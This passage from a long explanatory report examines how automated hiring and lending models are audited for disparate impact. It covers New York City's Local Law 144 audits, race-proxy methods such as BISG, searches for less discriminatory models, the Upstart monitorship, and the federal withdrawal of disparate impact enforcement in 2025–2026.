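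Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The team could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a 2024 successor, although the law requires a new audit every year.

Published results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. In the 2024 study, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because an audit that combines race and sex may report more than 20 ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men with women alone.

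The poor quality of the audits is a bigger problem than the ratios they report. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law says. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The audits of HireVue tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted seem to share results from the same analyses. The pooling rule may well allow this, but the shared results reveal little about any of the four companies.

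In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all of these applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had passed either none or all of them. Applied to the insurer's 1,000 blank answers, this method gives a pass rate for Black applicants between 10% and 81%, and a ratio between 0.2 and 1.6. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was still 28%.

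Enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement system ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, of which it had received two, according to Hoodline (2026). The number may be low partly because complaints got lost. DLA Piper notes that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32.

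The department had warned the City Council that it was poorly suited to the job because it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond complaints, to study why complaints were so few, or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had flagged. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement anyway, though they work for a consultancy that sells these audits and so have an interest in employers believing it.

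As of late 2026, there is somewhat more reason to expect change. The department has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, and a budget for many more staff. In May 2026 a City Council bill proposed an office with an online complaint portal. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) lists actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company and employment agencies, and describes none of them as a Local Law 144 case.

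### What pooling hid at one vendor

Researchers rarely get employers' own records, which would show what the published audits leave out. Bommasani and colleagues obtained them from a vendor called pymetrics. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 42% of applicants scored too low to be recommended. The researchers treat these applicants as rejected because an employer with some 2,400 applications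 per position is unlikely to read theirs.

In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest. The researchers' aggregate ratios were also above 0.8 for every combination of race and sex. A Local Law 144 audit of these recommendations could have reported no ratio below 0.8.

The results were different when each position was tested separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact after correction for the number of tests, compared with 136 before correction. Those 82 positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact, and those 47 received about 15% of their applications. If the models had recommended each group at the same rate as the most-recommended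 group in each of those positions, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants. When Black women were tested as a separate group, 44% of their applications went to positions that showed adverse impact on them.

The vendor aimed to remove disparities from each model during development, and outside researchers whose study it funded had confirmed that seven of its models worked under that constraint. A model can evidently meet the constraint on development data and still show a gap among actual applicants.

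Only 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers expect this to make their count too low, which is right for the number of people affected but less certain for the share of positions. Title VII mostly doesn't apply to the many applicants outside the United States, and the most common city in the data was London. The researchers also couldn't test validity or look for less discriminatory models, so the study can't establish that any employer broke the law. Games may also behave differently from résumé screeners.

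In the same data, people who applied to several positions were rejected by all of them more often than independent decisions would produce. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all four. The actual figure was 10%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or only about 20 people, were rejected by all ten. The researchers found the same pattern at every number of applications when they used each position's actual rejection rate. As a check, they reanalyzed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. There, a calculation that assumed independent decisions predicted repeated rejection well.

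The excess arose because the vendor kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for every other client, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant's chances throughout that period. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. No one was rejected by all of them, but an applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

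It is harder to say whether these repeated rejections are unfair. If the games measure something that every job needs, the same people should fail repeatedly, but Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality to test this. Disparate impact law doesn't settle the question either, because an applicant whom 20 employers reject for the same bad reason has no claim unless the reason also falls more heavily on a protected group.

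### What would survive without the doctrine

Employers look for equally accurate models with a smaller gap between groups because a plaintiff might otherwise find one first and use it in a disparate impact claim. If Congress or the courts removed disparate impact from Title VII, employers would lose that reason to search. They would have no strong commercial reason to prefer the model with the smaller gap, apart from their reputation and perhaps a wider choice of recruits.

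Validation would lose less if disparate impact liability ended, because psychologists developed the methods and employers want to know whether a tool picks good workers. But the legal trigger for validation would disappear, along with the burden of proof that makes a company document its evidence job by job. Many employers would probably settle for a vendor's general accuracy figure. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair who opposes the federal retreat, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law has one lasting question for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Employers could still ask that question without the doctrine, but rejected applicants would have much less power to make them answer it.

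Ending disparate impact liability would mainly remove the legal terms used to describe the ratios between groups' selection rates. Auditors could still calculate the ratios, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires them. The 0.8 threshold would be of only historical interest, which would be a small loss. But the calculation needs applicants' race and sex, and employers ask for these largely because federal law gives them a reason to keep records. If they stopped asking, auditors could not calculate the ratios. This seems the most serious practical risk, since many applicants already leave the form blank.

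Companies might publish audit results more readily without disparate impact liability, because posting an impact ratio of 0.7 gives a plaintiff the start of a disparate impact case. Much improvement seems unlikely, though, because New York's disappointing record began before April 2025, while federal agencies still backed the doctrine. Employers there could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and almost nobody checked.

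## How lending models are audited

Most lenders don't know their applicants' race because Regulation B, a federal credit rule, generally bars them from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The ban keeps this information from loan officers who might misuse it, but also from anyone checking their decisions. An auditor of a credit card or car lender therefore has to estimate each applicant's race before calculating any ratio that compares racial groups.

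The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race. Other lenders may collect it if they use it to test for discrimination, but they generally don't, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models. One reason is that regulators have accepted estimates of race instead.

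### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard race proxy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the bureau's staff calculated it:

1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of people with each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. For example, 73% of people called Smith are non-Hispanic white.
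2. Find the applicant's census block group, a small neighborhood area, and work out what share of each racial group's adults nationwide live there.
3. Combine the two figures with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

For step 3, Bayes' theorem gives

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) / P(place | surname)

where the vertical bar means "given". The bottom of the fraction is the same for every race, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The difficulty is P(place | race, surname), because the census doesn't publish where people of each race and surname live. BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated, so P(place | race) can stand in for it. This leaves

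P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a country has 160 million white adults and 40 million Black adults, and equal numbers of each have the applicant's surname. The surname alone then gives a probability of 0.5 for each group. The applicant's block group has 800 white adults, or 0.0005% of all white adults, and 600 Black adults, or 0.0015% of all Black adults, so a Black adult is three times as likely as a white adult to live there. Weighting the surname probabilities by this ratio gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white. Dividing each by their sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.75 that the applicant is Black and 0.25 that the applicant is white.

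The applicant is probably Black even though the neighborhood has more white than Black residents. The surname figure already accounts for the country having four times as many white people as Black people, so using the neighborhood's own racial mix would count that difference twice.

### How race proxies distort the results

BISG's overall accuracy is often in the low-to-mid 80% range, according to *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method. It is much less reliable for Black Americans. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared BISG with the race that small business owners reported when borrowing from a pandemic relief program. BISG made more than twice as many errors about who was Black as correct identifications of Black borrowers. Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery, while Hispanic and Asian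 surnames are more distinctive.

The errors also follow a pattern. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census undercounts minority groups and that its surname list omits many of their rarer names. The CFPB dropped anyone whose name was missing from the list, and expected this to remove about a tenth of records. BISG also tends to classify minority applicants in affluent neighborhoods as white. These may be the applicants with the best chance of approval, so those it classifies as Black may not be typical of Black applicants.

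An auditor then uses these race probabilities to calculate approval rates. One method classifies applicants as Black if their probability of being Black is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and excludes anyone below the threshold for every group. Another method, weighting, counts an applicant with a 0.75 probability of being Black and a 0.25 probability of being white as 0.75 of an applicant in the Black group and 0.25 in the white group.

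Weighting can hide a gap completely, even though it seems the more careful method. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.75 probability of being Black, and 75 of them are. The lender approves 30 of the 75 Black applicants (40%) and 15 of the 25 white applicants (60%). Weighting assigns three-quarters of the 45 approvals to the Black group and a quarter to the white group, which gives both an approval rate of 45%. It can detect gaps between neighborhoods or between surnames, but not between people whose name and address give the same probability. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan et al., 2023) finds that the usual methods often understate disparities for this kind of reason, even when the race predictions are broadly accurate.

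The same effect appears in real loan data. Greenwald and colleagues studied applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace for small business loans, and used software to classify applicants' race from their LinkedIn photographs. The gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points using the photographs and 1.3 using BISG. They argue that lenders may contribute to this difference, because a lender whose examiners use BISG can shrink its measured gap by lending to people who aren't Black but whose names and addresses suggest that they are. The data are consistent with this, but misclassification alone would also shrink the gap.

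Some of the bias can be corrected. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) fits a regression of approvals on the race probabilities, which can recover gaps that weighting hides. It also adjusts the probabilities for applicants' incomes. On partly simulated data from Los Angeles mortgages, the method cut the typical error in the Black-white approval ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. An error of 10 points could make a ratio of 0.78 look like 0.88. The method assumes that surname has no effect on approval among people of the same race. This assumption is less plausible if the proxy also uses addresses, since neighborhoods affect credit in other ways.

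Proxies can also exaggerate disparities. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that using proxy race in a price regression mixes the groups together, which on its own shrinks the measured gap. For example, if Black borrowers pay 2 percentage points more interest, and 75% of the people labeled Black and 10% of the people labeled white are Black, the measured gap is 0.75 × 2 − 0.10 × 2 = 1.3 points. But in tests on North Carolina voter records and car insurance premiums, some estimates were larger than those based on self-reported race. The proxy's errors were correlated with neighborhood wealth and racial mix, which also affected prices. Earlier studies of mortgages found overestimates too.

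An auditor who estimates borrowers' race can't assume that the true gap between groups is always bigger than the measured one. Critics raised this problem when the CFPB used proxies for race in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, and questioned whether estimated race could support such large penalties. A measured ratio of 0.82 based on BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8.

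### Approval ratios, score gaps and price gaps

One of the three measures of disparity that lenders commonly use is the approval ratio, which is the adverse impact ratio applied to loans. The comparison group is usually white applicants or men.

The standardized mean difference compares scores instead of decisions. It is one group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the earlier example with average scores of 60 and 57 and a standard deviation of 10, it is about −0.3. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, it doesn't change with the cut-off, so it is useful for lenders, which often change their cut-offs and also use scores to set prices. But it doesn't show how many people were refused a loan.

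To audit prices, an auditor usually runs a regression that predicts the interest rate from race and controls such as loan size, loan length and credit score. The coefficient on race is the price gap between otherwise similar borrowers. The result depends largely on which controls the auditor chooses. If a model sets rates from 40 inputs and the auditor controls for all 40, the gap will be zero, even if one input hurts Black borrowers and has no predictive value. Controlling for every input is appropriate when looking for disparate treatment, such as car dealers adding a larger markup for some customers. A disparate impact test needs fewer controls, or none.

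One lawyer whom Black and colleagues interviewed described a different approach, in which the bank compares the model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past default rates. The bank treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the difference between groups. This calibration check establishes that the model isn't exaggerating a group's risk, but not whether another model could predict default equally well and approve more applicants from that group.

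### Who does the testing

Every regulated lender in the interviews had a fair lending team, which typically rates each model by how directly it affects customers and then checks its inputs. One former regulator described lists of red inputs (prohibited), yellow inputs (needing more analysis) and green inputs (clearly linked to creditworthiness). This review looks mainly for disparate treatment, including neutral-looking inputs that stand in for race. Only the riskiest models, such as those for approvals and pricing, get a full disparate impact test, which often covers only race and sex, although ECOA also protects other groups.

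Many lenders don't let model developers see race estimates or fairness test results, because they fear that using race in development could itself be unlawful. An engineer said developers would be told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. One lender gives developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it, since someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information. Interviewees complained that keeping developers from this information made large models harder to fix, and one left a job partly because of it.

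### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The traditional search drops one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether disparity falls much more than accuracy. A lender can also swap inputs. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of replacing one type of credit score with another that has a smaller disparity. Most of the lenders in the interviews still relied on dropping one input at a time. This works poorly for a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, because the remaining inputs make up for the one removed.

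A few lenders instead train thousands of models. A thorough search would go roughly like this:

1. The lender states what the model is for, usually predicting default, and picks a measure of accuracy. A common one is the AUC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.
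2. It decides how much accuracy it would give up, ideally before seeing any results.
3. It trains many alternatives with different inputs, settings and random starting points.
4. It tests each one on past loans that the models haven't learned from, and records the AUC and the approval ratio.
5. It plots each model as a point, with accuracy on one axis and the approval ratio on the other. Most models can be ignored because another model beats them on both. The rest form a frontier, along which less disparity costs some accuracy.
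6. It takes the frontier models with acceptable accuracy and checks that they don't create a new disparity for another group, such as women or older people. It then retests them on fresh data, because the best of a thousand models is partly just lucky.
7. It chooses a model and records the reasons, including why it rejected the others.

Suppose a lender has 20,000 white applicants and 5,000 Black applicants, and its search produces the alternative below. Both models approve 14,250 people.

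| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.777 |
| White applicants approved | 12,000 (60%) | 11,800 (59%) |
| Black applicants approved | 2,250 (45%) | 2,450 (49%) |
| Approval ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Expected defaults | 710 | 725 |

The alternative gives loans to 200 more Black applicants and 200 fewer white applicants. If each default costs $4,000, the 15 extra defaults cost the lender $60,000.

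### Why such alternatives exist, and how long to look

Many models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 1,000 applicants have nearly the same risk and the lender can approve 500 of them. Almost any 500 would default at about the same rate, but the number of Black applicants among them could vary widely. Models rank such applicants differently because their inputs contain overlapping information about risk. One model might rely on the number of missed payments and another on the time since the last one. These predict default about equally well, but one may differ more between groups. Random details of training, such as which records the model learns from, can affect which one it relies on.

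*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it. Plaintiffs could rarely find such alternatives because they had neither the data nor the model.

Lenders object that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The lender decides what it costs to train another model and what a given reduction in disparity is worth. After each model, the procedure calculates an upper limit on the improvement the lender can expect from one more, and the lender stops when that limit is worth less than the cost. The lender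 can then show the calculation to a court.

On public credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. This is expected if every model comes from the same random process, because the 61st then has only a one in 61 chance of being the best so far. But the guarantee covers only the training process that the lender chose to repeat, so retraining the same model 60 times doesn't show what better data would have done.

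There are also limits to what searching can achieve. If 10% of one group and 20% of another would default, a perfect model would approve 90% and 80%, a ratio of 0.89, and any model with a smaller gap would make mistakes. Real credit models are far from perfect, so they have more room to improve. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that finding the best possible model is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. In some of their tests on real data, generating alternatives at random produced models with a smaller disparity, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

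Laufer and colleagues worry more about evidence in court. A plaintiff who has the lender's data can almost always build a model that looks better on those data by fitting it to people whose outcomes are already known. Developers guard against this by testing on data they have held back, but by the time of a trial there may be none left. Laufer and colleagues therefore think courts need a standard of reasonableness and should be wary of an alternative model much more complex than the original.

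Lenders also see repayment only for people they approved, so nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. In the invented example, the 725 defaults are partly a guess. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test of whether an alternative exists. A model counts as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. The test starts by assuming that no such model exists, so a lender with little data would tend to pass.

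### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The law doesn't specify how close an alternative model's performance must be to the current model's, so lenders set their own limits. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper about applying consumer protection law to algorithms, lists three rules. Some lenders accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, some accept one within the margin of error of the current model's performance, and others accept one that outperforms their previous model, even if it is less accurate than the current one.

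Some lenders won't accept any loss of model performance to reduce a disparity. A vendor told Black and colleagues that developers would call a change of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept the same loss for a smaller disparity. This seems a fair question. The current model is usually the one that scored highest on the chosen measure, so a rule that allows no loss excludes nearly every alternative before the search starts.

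Fair lending teams usually can't decide whether a lender adopts an alternative model, because executives can reject it and accept the legal risk. Several interviewees said that much of the work was documenting why the lender had kept its model. One bank often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them as standard practice.

### The Upstart monitorship

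The most complete public record of this argument concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose models use applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges serving mostly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding, but in December 2020 it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, test its model as an independent monitor. The firm worked with two technical consultancies and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

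The last of them, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), summarizes the results. The monitor found no strong evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though it couldn't rule out combinations of inputs. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some higher interest rates, but the gaps were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern. The gap in approval rates for Black applicants did meet it. The monitor compared approval rates without controls, and any statistically significant ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

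The monitor then searched for other models by varying the settings and the combinations of inputs. It found one that would probably have reduced the disparity for Black applicants with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but Upstart had already updated its model by the time the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same search methods for future updates.

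Upstart accepted nearly all of this. Before testing began, it had stopped grouping colleges by average SAT and ACT scores and had adjusted its figures so that graduates of minority-serving colleges had the same average income as other graduates. It later adopted the 0.90 trigger, but planned to use its newest debiasing method for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80.

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up. Suppose the lender tests the invented pair of models on 100,000 past loans. The current model's AUC is 0.780, with a margin of error from 0.772 to 0.788. The monitor called this range the Uncertainty Interval and would accept the alternative, because its AUC of 0.777 falls inside it. Upstart would measure the difference between the models directly. That difference is 0.003, with a margin of error from 0.001 to 0.005. It is much more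 certain than either score because both models mostly misjudge the same borrowers. The alternative is slightly but reliably worse, so Upstart could reject it.

Upstart said its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are sensitive to risk. The monitor replied that a reliable difference in accuracy can still be too small to matter, and that lenders who demand equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, which would make the testing "window-dressing". The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

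Upstart's method is better for finding out whether accuracy falls. The monitor asked the more useful question of whether the fall matters, but a margin of error is a poor way to answer it. Margins of error shrink as test data grow, so a lender with four times as many loans would have to give up only about half as much accuracy. A dollar estimate, like the $60,000 in the example, seems a better way to judge. The monitor did estimate the business effects of switching, and found that Upstart would have gained directly but might have been hurt indirectly through effects on its lenders and investors.

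### What federal examiners found

Upstart volunteered for its audit, but most lenders test because the CFPB and the bank regulators can inspect them at any time, without waiting for a complaint. In hiring, by contrast, the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that lending examinations influenced their work more than the risk of a lawsuit did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

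The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes the most demanding of these examinations. At credit card lenders, examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants, and that some scoring models contributed to the gap. The examiners then used open-source debiasing software to build alternative models, keeping the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that seemed to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy. They told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves and to document the business need for each model, the standard for meeting it and the reasons for their choice.

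Examiners found that some car lenders' models used more than 1,000 inputs, including many not traditionally used in credit scoring. The lenders kept any input that improved accuracy, without measuring by how much, even when their own analysis had flagged it as a strong predictor of race or another protected trait. They also hadn't checked that the reasons they gave rejected applicants were accurate.

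These findings support the view that alternatives are common. But the bureau didn't name the lenders or publish any figures, so outsiders can't tell what it meant by "comparable", the same question that was in dispute at Upstart. Lawyers on Troutman's podcast *The FinReg Frontier* said the bureau released the document on the last Friday before the change of administration.

### What lenders have done since the rule changed

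The CFPB's rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B took effect in July 2026, but the bureau had already stopped testing for it in examinations. If the interviewees were right about why lenders test, the end of those examinations' disparate impact testing matters more than the change in the regulation's wording. Lending might come to resemble insurance, where a vendor who worked with insurers saw little regular testing and thought companies would test only if required to.

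There is little evidence of what lenders have done since the rule came out, because fair lending tests and examinations are confidential and Black and colleagues finished their interviews before then. The best available guide is the predictions in lawyers' advice. In *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the law firm Venable expects mortgage lenders to keep testing, because borrowers can still sue them for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and some card, car and personal lenders to cut back.

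Venable advises against abandoning the tests. States can still bring cases, as Massachusetts did against a student lender that settled in 2025, and a later administration could review today's loans within ECOA's five-year time limit. But Venable also explains why a lender might prefer not to search for alternative models. A record of a better model that the lender rejected would help a Black applicant's lawsuit. If the lender adopts the better model, the record could help an applicant from a group that fared worse as a result, such as one of the 200 white applicants in the invented example.

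## What federal agencies have withdrawn and what the statutes still require

The CFPB's credit rule is one of about a dozen federal actions against disparate impact since April 2025. Agencies have stopped using the theory in investigations, examinations and lawsuits, and have rewritten rules and guidance that relied on it. Congress has not amended Title VII, the FHA or ECOA in response, and the Supreme Court has not overruled its disparate impact decisions under them. The agencies' actions have therefore changed who enforces the doctrine much more than what the statutes forbid. The doctrine's status is in doubt mainly for credit, where its legal basis was always weakest.

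### The executive order and what followed

Opposition to disparate impact liability long predates the current administration. Procaccini (2015), in *Stemming the Rising Risk of Credit Inequality*, described the fight over the FHA as "one offensive in a far more ambitious campaign" to eliminate the doctrine altogether. On April 23, 2025, President Trump made eliminating it government policy by signing Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, whether it comes from a statute or a regulation.

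A president can tell agencies which cases to bring, but cannot repeal a statute or stop a rejected applicant from suing. How much further the withdrawal went depended on what each agency could do with its own rules.

| Date | Agency | Instrument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks | Examination handbook | Examiners stop looking for disparate impact |
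| August 2025 | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks | Examination manual | Same |
| September 2025 | EEOC | Internal instruction | Staff close charges based only on disparate impact |
| December 10, 2025 | Justice Department | Final rule | Repeals the disparate impact parts of its Title VI rules |
| January 2026 | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Proposed rule | Would delete its FHA disparate impact rule and leave the standard to courts |
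| April 22, 2026, effective July 21 | CFPB | Final rule | Removes disparate impact from Regulation B |
| June 9 and 12, 2026 | Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Two legal opinions | Calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional; reads ECOA as covering only intentional discrimination |
| July 6, 2026 | EEOC | Final interpretive rule | Rescinds its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action |
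| July 31, 2026 | Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring | Interim final rule | Removes the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules |
| August 7, 2026 | FTC | Policy statement | Ends disparate impact claims of any kind |
| October 2026 | EEOC | Commission vote | Rescinds 2012 guidance on criminal records |

Of the federal withdrawals, the Justice Department's repeal of its Title VI disparate impact rules comes closest to ending disparate impact liability in the area it covers. Title VI bars race discrimination by recipients of federal funds, and it seldom applies to hiring or ordinary lending. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI, so once the department repealed its rules for the programs it funds, nobody else could enforce them. Title VII, the FHA and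 possibly ECOA still give private plaintiffs a disparate impact claim.

A worker can still file a charge with the EEOC, but the agency will no longer investigate one based only on disparate impact. It will instead send the worker a notice permitting a lawsuit. The agency justified its priorities partly by calling intentional discrimination "more egregious", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". She seems right about the practical effect, because an applicant rejected by a résumé screener usually can't see their own score or anyone else's, while an EEOC investigator could demand both from the employer at no cost to the applicant.

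In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal record checks, one of the most common automated filters. The guidance set out best practices for employers who screen applicants with any kind of criminal history (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the FTC gave up two kinds of claim. The first was disparate impact under ECOA, which it had mostly used against car dealers. The second was "unfair discrimination" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention discrimination. From 2022, Democratic majorities on the commission added unfair discrimination counts to several complaints, beginning with one against the dealer Passport Automotive. In 2020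 Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, had urged the agency to use its unfairness power against discriminatory algorithms across the economy, which would presumably have included those sold by vendors of hiring tools.

No court ruled on the FTC's theory. In 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected a nearly identical theory from the CFPB, partly because Congress had given the bureau power over discrimination only in specific areas. The FTC therefore probably gave up a power it would have lost in court. Along with the statement, the FTC announced a 2–0 vote to modify some compliance obligations for Passport, another dealer called Napleton, and an individual formerly associated with a third dealer. The agency still brings disparate treatment cases under ECOA, and it has separately proposed a statement on the accuracy of AI systems.

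### Two rulemakings on the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC split its repeal of the Uniform Guidelines into two rulemakings. One covers the interpretive text, which contains the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. The other covers recordkeeping, including the duty to keep data for analyzing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC placed the interpretive repeal at the final rule stage without proposing it for public comment. The agency aimed to issue it in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. The recordkeeping repeal has to go through notice and comment, and the EEOC planned to propose it in July 2026. The agenda includes no explanation for the difference, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures*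 (2026). The most likely reason is that federal law lets agencies issue interpretive rules without asking for comments, while a duty to keep records binds employers and so requires notice and comment. The EEOC also skipped public comment when it rescinded its affirmative action guidelines, as DirectEmployers (2026) describes.

Law360 reported that the repeal was at the White House for review in October 2026. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so the Guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations, though the agency did not intend to enforce them.

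The EEOC's repeal would not bind the three other agencies that adopted the Guidelines in 1978, but the Guidelines now have little force at those agencies either. OPM, the successor to the Civil Service Commission, has removed them from its rules, though it still requires federal agencies to use job-related, professionally developed selection methods. The Justice Department's lawyers call them unconstitutional. The Labor Department applied them mostly to federal contractors, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

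Repealing the Guidelines would leave employers' liability in place but remove the government's instructions for defending against it. The insurer in the earlier example, whose screener passed Black applicants for claims adjuster jobs at 70% of the white rate, would still have to prove in court that the screener was job-related, but could no longer cite a current federal standard for that proof. National Law Review calls it an open question whether judges will keep relying on the Guidelines' validation principles. They probably will to some extent, since the principles came largely from industrial psychology and expert witnesses will keep using them. The four-fifths rule would matter even less in court than it does now.

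The recordkeeping repeal could have the larger practical effect. Seyfarth notes that employers have relied on these rules and on the annual workforce reports as their legal basis for asking applicants about race and sex. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending those reports.

### What needs Congress or the Supreme Court

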